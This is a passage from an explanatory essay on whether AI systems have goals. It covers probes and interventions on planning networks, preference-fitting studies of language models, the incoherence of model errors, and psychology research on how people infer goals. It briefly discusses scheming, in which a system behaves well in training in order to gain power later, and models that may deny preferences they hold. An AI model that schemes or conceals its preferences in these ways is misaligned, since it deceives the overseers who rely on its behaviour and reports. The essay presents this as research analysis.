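3. Adjust the weights until the guesses are as accurate as possible, then test the probe on new mazes.

Suppose the network has only two units, with activations of 2 and 1. If the weights for "left" are 1 and −1, and those for "right" are −1 and 1, then "left" scores 2 − 1 = 1 and "right" scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the probe predicts "left".

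A probe this simple can compute little itself, but a large enough classifier could learn to find cheese in the raw picture. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the network's input. If it does just as well there, the probe's success on the network's activations is no evidence of what the network has computed.

The researcher has to change the signal to learn whether it affects the mouse's movements. Adding the weights for "right" to the activations turns 2 and 1 into 1 and 2, and the probe's output switches to right. If the mouse turns right, although the cheese is still on the left, the signal helps to control its movements. If the mouse goes left as before, either the network doesn't use the signal or it holds the same information somewhere else. Any large disturbance might change what a network does, so a careful researcher also adds random numbers of a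 similar size and compares the effects.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Good play therefore seems to require looking ahead.

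The network learned the game by reinforcement learning, and its programmers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Earlier researchers had noticed that, like a planner, it solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps first. But observers had also taken *Portia* spiders for planners, and a large stock of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour here. As with AlphaGo, we can't tell from the moves alone what kind of process produces them.

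Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Both describe the network's own future behaviour, so an observer can check them only once the game is over.

The network has 32 activations for each square in each of its three layers, so a probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores what it will do on a square in the activations for that square.

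When the researchers drew the probe's outputs on the board as arrows, most of them joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew as the network ran, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some puzzles the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. When the network had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows became more accurate at predicting what it later did.

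The researchers then built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

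| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the network from it. Their results also varied widely from probe to probe. The trained probes still did much better in every layer. In the published examples, the arrows on the rest of the board changed too, so the intervention altered the plan and not just the next move. Copies of the network saved during training show that it began to benefit from extra computing time at about the stage when its plans became readable.

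This is good evidence that the network plans, which its behaviour alone had not settled. It is weaker evidence that researchers could find an unknown goal. Bush and colleagues already knew the network's goal, because Sokoban has only one aim, and they could work out what to look for from the layout of the board. If the probes had failed, the network might still have been planning in terms that nobody had thought of. They found similar signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

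Language models can also select an end before generating the text that leads to it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. They found that before the model wrote the line's first word, its internal activity already represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed the activity representing "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Arghal and colleagues cite this as one of several studies that found language models choosing later words in advance. However, this end lasts for only one line of verse, which is much shorter than the goals that worry people about AI.

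### A classifier for goal-directedness

The Sokoban probes test for a particular plan. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness in general. Ngo mentored the project, about four years after the pessimistic comment.

Xu and Rivera began with the problem that every policy is the best one for some reward function. They asked how many reward functions a policy is good for, on the assumption that aimless policies are good for very few. Imagine two ways of producing a policy at random. One picks an action at random for every state of the world. The other gives every possible move a random reward between −1 and 1 and then finds a policy that is best, or nearly best, for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy is

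probability of getting it from random rewards / probability of getting it from random actions

In a world with ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, so choosing actions at random produces any particular policy about once in a million attempts. If optimising for random rewards produces that policy once in 100,000 attempts, its score is the ratio of the two probabilities, about 10. A policy that stays put in every state scores much lower, because it is best only if no state is worth leaving.

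Nobody can check every reward function to calculate this directly. Instead, the researchers produce equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell which way produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability of p that a policy came from random rewards, the estimated score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. Xu and Rivera also tested their version of a simple goal, which rewards only a few of the possible moves. This favours policies that look ahead, because the nearest reward may be many steps away.

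In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy tends to stay in its current state, followed by how many other states it keeps within reach. Both make sense, since an agent with almost any goal does better if it keeps its options open.

The researchers then studied a language model, Llama-2-7B, to which the definition doesn't directly apply. They trained some copies of the model with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) of worked maths problems, and others with feedback on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. The one-token and ten-token versions were meant to resemble a goal that rewards only a few states. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the copies apart, and it still put them in the right order after training on a different set of maths problems.

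It is much less clear what the classifier detected. Nobody knows which of these copies is more goal-directed, so the scores can't be checked against a correct answer. Xu and Rivera acknowledge this problem, and argue that the classifier measures something real because it also works on new data. It probably does, but it may only be measuring how much feedback a model received. A model that gets feedback on one random word of a solution is still learning to predict the same text, and there is no obvious reason for it to be more directed at distant outcomes than a model that gets feedback on every word.

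### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B an outcome to reach as it moved through grids. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. For each combination they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in all. The share of the model's moves that were the best available fell from 97 per cent in the smallest grids to 79 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in grids without inner walls to 67 per cent in full mazes.

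Rotating the grids made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. It was again drawn to a useless key when the researchers gave it two equally short paths with a key on one of them. It picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting.

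They also examined how the model represented the grid, because a wrong move can come from a wrong belief as well as from a weak goal. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. A simple probe of the kind used on the Sokoban network was right at most 39 per cent of the time. A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It marked the true goal square as the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it also marked many of the surrounding squares. At most 30 per cent of the squares it marked as the goal were correct.

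The researchers then checked whether the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's map. Between 42 and 74 per cent would have been, depending on the size of the grid, and they concluded that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If this method works, it can settle questions like whether the CoinRun network failed to recognise the coin or lacked the goal of reaching it, which would look the same from its moves.

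This evidence is not very strong. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so quite a few wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the probe's map (97 per cent against 90 per cent in the smallest grids). The model must therefore have had information that the probe did not recover, and the probe may have caused some of the errors in the map.

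GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves, and the researchers compared its activations just before and just after it did so.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 40% | 54% |
| Next four moves, all correct | 13% | 9% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 6% | 3% |

Random guessing would get four moves right only 0.25⁴ = 0.4 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some of the plan. Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a broad view of the grid to the next action. The plan may also have moved into the written reasoning, which the model can use later without keeping a copy in the probed activations. Unlike the Sokoban researchers, Arghal and colleagues didn't alter what they found in the activations to see whether the model would act differently, and they leave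 that to future work.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A model that heads for one goal in a maze may pursue something different elsewhere. If it has goals of its own, they should show up as consistent preferences across many situations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

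They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average, so that a close choice can go either way:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((average for x − average for y) / √(variance for x + variance for y))

Here Φ gives the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution falls below a given number. If x and y have averages of 2 and 1, and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing x is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

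Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, like the preferences of the man with the drinks. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations, and did so more accurately in larger models.

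This result is more impressive than fitting a utility function to a twitching robot. The 500 outcomes were fixed in advance and form 124,750 possible pairs, but the fit uses only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. Most patterns of answers could not be described with so few numbers. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

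Some of the values were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve showing how each model's utility rose with the number of lives saved in a given country, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth as much as one in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged this finding. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the same 11 countries. When the scale had four answers, each favouring one person or the other, the model again preferred some countries. When they added a fifth answer, "no preference", the model chose it for every pair. They concluded that the inequality was largely a product of the forced choice.

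Their experiment doesn't fully explain the ten-to-one figure. A model forced to choose between two lives it values equally might break the tie the same way each time, but that wouldn't lead it to save one person instead of several. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model might deny having such preferences if someone asked it outright, and developers do train models to say that all lives matter equally. The critics point out that their own method of calculating the preferences was different, and they don't claim that every such evaluation is invalid. The model expresses one preference when it can decline to choose and another when it can't, and which of these is its real preference depends on a normative assumption about how its answers relate to its goals.

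Forced choice also guarantees part of the result, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" will almost inevitably seem to have a view about every pair of options, as the completeness axiom requires. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with two extra answers, one for liking both options equally and one for "it depends". The models chose one of these extra answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. They have far fewer definite preferences than the fitted utilities suggest, but this doesn't show that they lack preferences, since people also leave many comparisons open.

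The most important question for goal-directedness is whether a model's preferences affect what it does, as a hungry rat that likes sucrose will work for it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would rescue from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but such an answer is still only a statement about what the model would do in an imagined situation.

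Later studies found a weaker connection with behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven newer models correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the consistency itself is easy to reproduce. But the researchers' behavioural experiments showed a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as an incentive to do better work, with no reliable effect. It also cites Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate consistency when they studied models' choices as well as their stated preferences. The fitted utilities may therefore describe a stable way of answering questions about preferences, which influences action much less than a person's goals usually do.

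### Steady pursuit of the wrong goal, or a mess

Mistakes provide another test. If a system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, its failures should all point the same way, as the CoinRun network's did. If it has no stable goal, its failures should be scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of the two patterns AI systems show. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

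error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Half 10, half 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
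| Half 6, half 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The researchers used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025.

Models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but considerably more incoherent. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. A forced choice between two answers would have hidden most of this variety.

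Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

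A model's incoherence can rise even as its behaviour becomes less erratic. If a better model reduces bias² from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, its answers vary much less, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This is because incoherence measures the share of the remaining error that comes from variance, and that error may be small. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance. If a model's variance is 16, the average of 32 attempts has a variance of 0.5. But a system acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

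Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable for tasks like theirs, which have a known right answer and where, as they point out, the training objective was probably not badly wrong. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore compatible with a larger model coherently pursuing a wrong goal, as the CoinRun network did. A wrong answer to a physics question is also poor evidence about hidden goals, since getting it wrong would serve few goals. The results do count against the idea that greater ability automatically brings coherence.

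### Is a goal a thing inside the network?

Researchers still disagree about what they should expect to find. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised one of the arguments in Carlsmith's report on scheming. According to this argument, a system with almost any goal could behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, whereas only a few goals would make it behave well for the reasons its designers intended. A well-behaved system would therefore be more likely to be a schemer.

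Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained neural networks fail on new data. Of all the networks that fit a set of training data, far more would fail on new data than succeed, but training usually produces ones that succeed. So counting the possible networks doesn't show which ones training will favour.

Belrose and Pope also questioned whether goals are things that can be counted. On a view they call goal realism, a network's goal is a distinct object inside it, separate from its behaviour. Training could then make the goal cheese, approval or power without changing anything else in the network. They prefer a reductionist view, on which a goal is people's shorthand for a great many dispositions to act in particular ways. On this view, someone who knew what a network would do in every situation would have nothing more to learn about its goals.

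Belrose later explained that the argument against goal realism was a backup. If it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, the counting argument fails whatever goals are. The backup was meant to answer anyone who might try to rescue the counting argument by treating goals as the basic possibilities and giving each the same chance.

One commenter thought this part of the essay mixed correct points with philosophical confusion, and that its conclusion was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans. If so, the brain may contain a separate goal where a language model does not, even though researchers can inspect the model far more thoroughly.

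The same commenter suggested a better version of the counting argument. Networks do well on new data partly because training favours compact solutions over long lists of special cases. A general search method combined with a goal is also compact, because it can replace a vast number of separate dispositions, just as the tic-tac-toe player that looks ahead replaces a table of replies. Training's tendency towards compact solutions could therefore also give networks something like a slot for a goal. The Sokoban network gives this some support, because it developed a search that nobody had built into it. But it always searched for ways to get boxes onto targets, so the experiment doesn't show that its goal was separate from its skill.

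Testing that would require changing a network's goal without changing its skill. Ulisse Mini and colleagues came close in 2023 with a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and by altering them they could partly redirect the network to other squares. Part of the network's goal was therefore represented in activations they could identify and change. But the network represented the cheese's position in several places at once, and in some mazes it went to the corner where the cheese had usually been in training.

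## How people understand one another without a formal theory

People work out one another's goals in seconds, without examining anyone's brain or having a definition of a goal. Psychologists call this ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others "mindreading". Ngo had it in mind when remarking that humans already have sophisticated machinery for reasoning about other agents. By contrast, Mini and colleagues had to examine and alter a network's activations to find part of one simple goal.

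Mindreading draws on several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose a woman at a bus stop pats her pockets, looks back at a café and says "Oh no". A man next to her can tell from her movements that she is searching for something, from her gaze where she thinks it is, and from her words that losing it matters to her. The setting suggests a phone or a purse. He attributes to her a goal (to get the thing back) and a belief (that it is in the café), and predicts that she will go back there even if the bus comes. If he notices her phone under the bench, he will still expect her to head for the café until someone tells her, because his prediction is based on her belief rather than his own.

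### The fighting triangles

People also attribute goals to things that plainly have no mind. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The rest saw living beings, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man is waiting for a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

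Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to treat the shapes as people, and asked about each one. The students largely agreed. All but one described the large triangle with a word such as "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 said the disc went into the rectangle out of fear or for protection. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One student saw a prisoner escaping from an executioner, and another saw parents arguing over a child. The shapes looked the same in both versions, so the earlier agreement must have come mostly from how they moved.

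The effect doesn't depend on that one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* introduced 32 new animations with various plots and showed them to 66 people. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* cites this work as evidence that clips of 13 to 23 seconds can convey rich stories about more than fighting. However, Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect how social a scene looks, and that this effect varies between people but is stable within each person. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* reports that monkeys did not respond to the films as people do, though it tested only a few animals, and scenes of mockery or seduction may not be relevant to monkeys.

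These experiments show that people attribute goals readily and often agree about them. They don't test whether people are accurate, because a cardboard triangle has no actual goal to compare their answers with. Heider and Simmel deliberately set aside whether the attributions were correct.

### What infants expect

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long infants look at it. They show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, and then change something. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, the researchers infer that the infant found that change more surprising.

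Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed two tests. In one, the small circle went straight to the larger one, and in the other it jumped as before. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants in a control group had watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, and they looked about equally at both tests, so a general interest in jumping can't explain the result. The infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest route available. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same expectation at nine months.

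In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as directed at a goal. Nine-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, so that the hand either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the same toy. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, so they had apparently registered which toy the person was after, and not just where the arm went. Six-month-olds reacted the same way to a hand, but infants who saw a rod touch the toy did not. In later experiments, five-month-olds reacted similarly to a box that moved by itself, so infants don't attribute goals only to people.

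Some well-known findings about infants have not replicated. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds use goals to predict actions. Infants watched a hand grasp one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the hand started to move but stopped before its direction was clear, and the infants looked ahead to the object it had grasped before. When Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in several laboratories for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, infants looked ahead along the hand's old path instead. They also note that an earlier study with an animated fish had given different results from Cannon and Woodward's. Another large project, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated a study in which infants had preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Across 37 laboratories and 567 infants,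 49 per cent chose the helper, which is no better than chance.

Neither failure overturns the experiments with the barrier and the toys. The helper study tested whom infants like, and an infant could understand what both puppets were doing and still prefer neither. The failure to predict matters more here. An infant who is surprised when a person grasps a different toy has noticed a goal only after the event. The man at the bus stop uses a goal to predict what happens next, and a formal account of goals would have to make such predictions possible.

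### Theory, simulation and efficiency

Researchers disagree about how mindreading works. One long-standing answer is that people have a theory of how minds work, with principles such as "people who want something, and believe that an action will get it, tend to do it". They may be unable to state the theory, just as most people can't state the grammar of their own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* reviews the arguments for and against this view.

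The best evidence that people understand one another by applying rules, rather than by imagining themselves in another's place, comes from mistakes children make. In an experiment that Ted Ruffman published in 1996, a child and an observer both saw someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads and hide it in a bag. Only the child knew that the bead was green. When asked what colour the observer thought it was, children tended to answer "red". A child who imagined being the observer would have had no reason to choose red over green. The children seem to have applied the false rule that people who haven't seen something get it wrong.

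The main difficulty for this view is saying what the theory contains. When people try to state its principles, most of what they produce is trivial, and the view's defenders often reply that the knowledge is unconscious. It also seems odd to say that people know about anger by postulating it to explain behaviour, when they have felt it themselves.

The rival view is that people use their own minds to simulate others. For example, someone can predict what a friend will say if asked for 17 + 26 by adding the numbers and assuming that she will also get 43, without a theory of how she does arithmetic. The philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon each proposed an account of this kind in 1986. Gordon describes the process as projection and correction, in which people start by treating the other person as like themselves and then adjust for the differences. *Folk Psychology*, a handbook chapter,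 calls such accounts "information-poor" because they don't require people to know any principles about how one mental state leads to another.

Infants' understanding of others develops in step with their own abilities, which gives some support to simulation. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes how young infants fail to pull a blanket towards them to get the toy on top of it, even when they are physically able to. Nor do they infer that someone who opens a box is after the toy inside. Older infants do both. This doesn't prove that they understand the other person by simulation, because both abilities could depend on grasping that acting on one object can be a way to reach another.

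A harder problem for simulation is that infants can understand actions they have never performed. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for things, and in Woodward's test they look equally at both outcomes, which researchers had taken as a sign that they need experience of reaching. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), which reports five experiments with 117 infants, suggests instead that three-month-olds have no fixed idea of whether a reach is aimed at an object or at a place. Once they had seen someone reach for the same object wherever it was, they expected her to keep doing so. Defenders of simulation could rightly reply that older children and adults may still use it, but mindreading would then have to start in some other way.

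In their own explanation of the barrier experiment, Csibra and Gergely propose that infants expect actions to be efficient ways of reaching a goal in the physical circumstances. This requires neither a theory of mental states nor a simulation. An infant can see an action, an end point and a barrier, and can work out from any two of them what the third is likely to be. Csibra and Gergely point out that the infant can form the right expectation without thinking that the small circle wants to reach the other one or that it believes the barrier is solid, which is how adults tend to describe the scene. The circle also has no arms, legs or face, which supports their explanation because infants could hardly have learned what to expect of it from moving their own bodies. By the end of their first year, infants apply the same standard to people, and Liu (2019) cites findings that they look longer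 when someone takes a roundabout route to a goal although a shorter one was open.

This explanation doesn't cover the woman at the bus stop. The efficient way to get her phone from under the bench is to bend down, but the man predicts that she will walk to the café. To predict this, he must keep track of a belief of hers that he knows is false. Children take years to learn to answer questions about false beliefs reliably. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Most three-year-olds say he will look where the chocolate is now, but by about five, most children correctly say he will look in the first cupboard. Even when no one has a false belief, the efficient action can depend on countless details. For example, whether a man who wants a biscuit will reach for the tin beside him depends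 on whether it is locked and, if so, whether he has the key.

Each explanation fits some of the evidence best, and they may describe different parts of the ability. Liu (2021) treats it as an open question whether infants have one coherent theory that combines what people want, see and bring about.

### A model with many uses

All three explanations assume that people who mindread are making some definite claim about what goes on in others. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, disagreed. "Folk psychology" is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and feelings. Godfrey-Smith likened it to a scientific model, an imagined system that researchers compare with a real one, whereas philosophers had usually likened it to a scientific theory, a description of how the world is. One scientist may use a model only to predict what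 a system will do, while another may take the same model to describe the system's inner workings. He calls these different construals of the model.

People use models of one another in similarly varied ways in everyday life. A driver who wonders whether the car ahead wants to turn left cares only about where it will go. A jury deciding whether a man feared for his life when he fired a gun cares about what was actually in his mind. Both use the same basic model, in which perceptions, beliefs and desires lead to actions, but the jury expects it to match the person much more closely. People can also start using the model before deciding how closely it should match. In 2003 a US marine asked for release as a conscientious objector, saying he didn't want to kill people. Anyone might ask what he had been thinking when he joined. People could discuss this for some time before having to decide whether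 they wanted a plausible reason or the thoughts he actually had.

Godfrey-Smith used the idea that people interpret one another using a model to explain why they can apply the same concepts to a neighbour, the neighbour's dog and a nation. He also allowed for a mixture of theory and simulation. An interpreter may know some general patterns, and may use their own reasoning to work out what a particular set of beliefs and desires would lead to. They can include fear in the model simply because they have felt it.

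If this is right, ordinary talk about goals allows both the account of goal-directedness that Shimi wanted and the one that Ngo wanted. Shimi's would depend only on behaviour, as the driver's judgement does, and Ngo's would describe the process behind the behaviour, as the jury's does. Studying ordinary talk more closely will not show which is correct, so someone who wants a formal account has to decide what it is for.

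The philosopher Daniel Stoljar objected that a statement can have a definite meaning even if people use it in various ways. For example, "He wanted to turn left" might always make the same claim, even though courts check it strictly and drivers loosely. Godfrey-Smith agreed that this was possible, and claimed only that his own view deserved consideration. His proposal is also hard to test because it permits so many construals. It suggests that children might learn to use the model before they have any construal of it, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik told him that the evidence does not support this.

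### Why people can manage without a formal account

People are much like the others they interpret. A formal account of a person would have to list what that person finds frightening, tempting or obvious, but other people mostly share these reactions and can use their own as a guide. For example, anyone who smells smoke in a cinema can predict that the rest of the audience will want to leave, because they want to leave too.

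Exact inference of goals may also be too slow to be useful. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem is NP-hard unless it is restricted, which means that the time needed by every known method that solves all cases grows explosively as the cases get larger. If a person might have any combination of 20 goals at once, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to consider, and with 40 goals there are about a trillion. With only three goals there are eight. The paper's keywords include "fixed-parameter tractability", the study of hard problems that become manageable when some part of them stays small.

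This result is compatible with a formal account of goals, because a problem can be exactly defined and still be hard to solve, as chess is. The difficulty applies to people too. Since they infer goals quickly, either they use shortcuts that sometimes give the wrong answer, or everyday situations are usually among the easy cases. Context probably helps to make them easy. At a bus stop, for example, only a few of the things a person might want are worth considering.

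Unlike the objects physicists study, people also help others to understand them. They say what they are doing and why. Drivers signal before they turn, and partners in a shared task exaggerate their movements, for instance by reaching in a higher arc, so that their target is obvious sooner. People conform to expectations too. A woman who has told her friends that she is training for a marathon has a new reason to go running, so their expectation makes her more likely to run. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this mindshaping, and argues that it explains much of the understanding that others credit to mindreading.

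The same features that make mindreading easy cause some of its failures. People who use their own minds to understand others tend to assume that others know what they know. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. They expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and couldn't imagine the taps without it. In Gordon's terms, they projected and didn't correct enough.

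People can also attribute too much of someone's behaviour to character. Heider and Simmel's students almost always saw the large triangle as an aggressive bully, even when they blamed the fight on the small triangle and the disc for teasing it, as two students did. Heider and Simmel suspected this was because the large triangle hit its opponent so relentlessly.

People's explanations of their own choices aren't fully reliable either. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people failed to notice, and many explained why they had chosen that face. If people can make up reasons for a choice on the spot, an observer who trusts those reasons will sometimes attribute goals to them that they never had.

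### Inverse planning

So far this supports Ngo's contrast between a mathematical account of goals, which may be out of reach, and a practical ability to understand one another, which works well enough. The strongest challenge is that researchers have described part of this ability mathematically. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people infer goals by running planning backwards. Planning finds actions that would achieve a given goal efficiently, so running it backwards means finding a goal that would have made the observed actions a sensible plan.

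The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely the goal was before the agent acted. The term before it is how likely an approximately rational agent with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an alien is on one side of a wall that has a gap in it, and wants to reach either A or B on the other side. The routes have these lengths:

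| Goal | Over the top of the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 steps | 13 steps |
| B | 12 steps | 10 steps |

Rational agents prefer short routes but sometimes make mistakes, so let each extra step halve a route's chances. An alien that wants A is then 2³ = 8 times as likely to go over the top as through the gap, which gives a probability of 8/9, or 0.89. An alien that wants B is 2² = 4 times as likely to use the gap, so it goes over the top with a probability of only 0.2. The observer thinks at first that A and B are equally likely, and then sees the alien go over the top:

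- A: 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.445
- B: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100
- probability of A: 0.445 / (0.445 + 0.100) = 0.82

If the wall had no gap, an alien would have to go over the top whatever its goal, and the probability of A would stay at 0.5. Going over the wall is therefore evidence of the alien's goal only when the wall has a gap. The infants who watched the circle jump were also sensitive to how a movement related to its setting.

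The observer can also predict the alien's next move. If an alien that wants A would turn upwards with probability 0.9, and one that wants B with probability 0.1, the chance of an upward turn is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.76.

Baker and colleagues tested this by showing people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and describing the dot as an intelligent alien. Their model treated the dot's path one step at a time rather than as a whole route. They compared four versions of the model observer. The first assumes the alien has one fixed goal, the second that its goal may change on the way, and the third that it may have a place to visit before its final goal. The fourth leaves out planning and assumes the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

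| Task | People | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Stop on the way | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal partway along a path | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| See a longer path, then judge the goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the path from a new starting point | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

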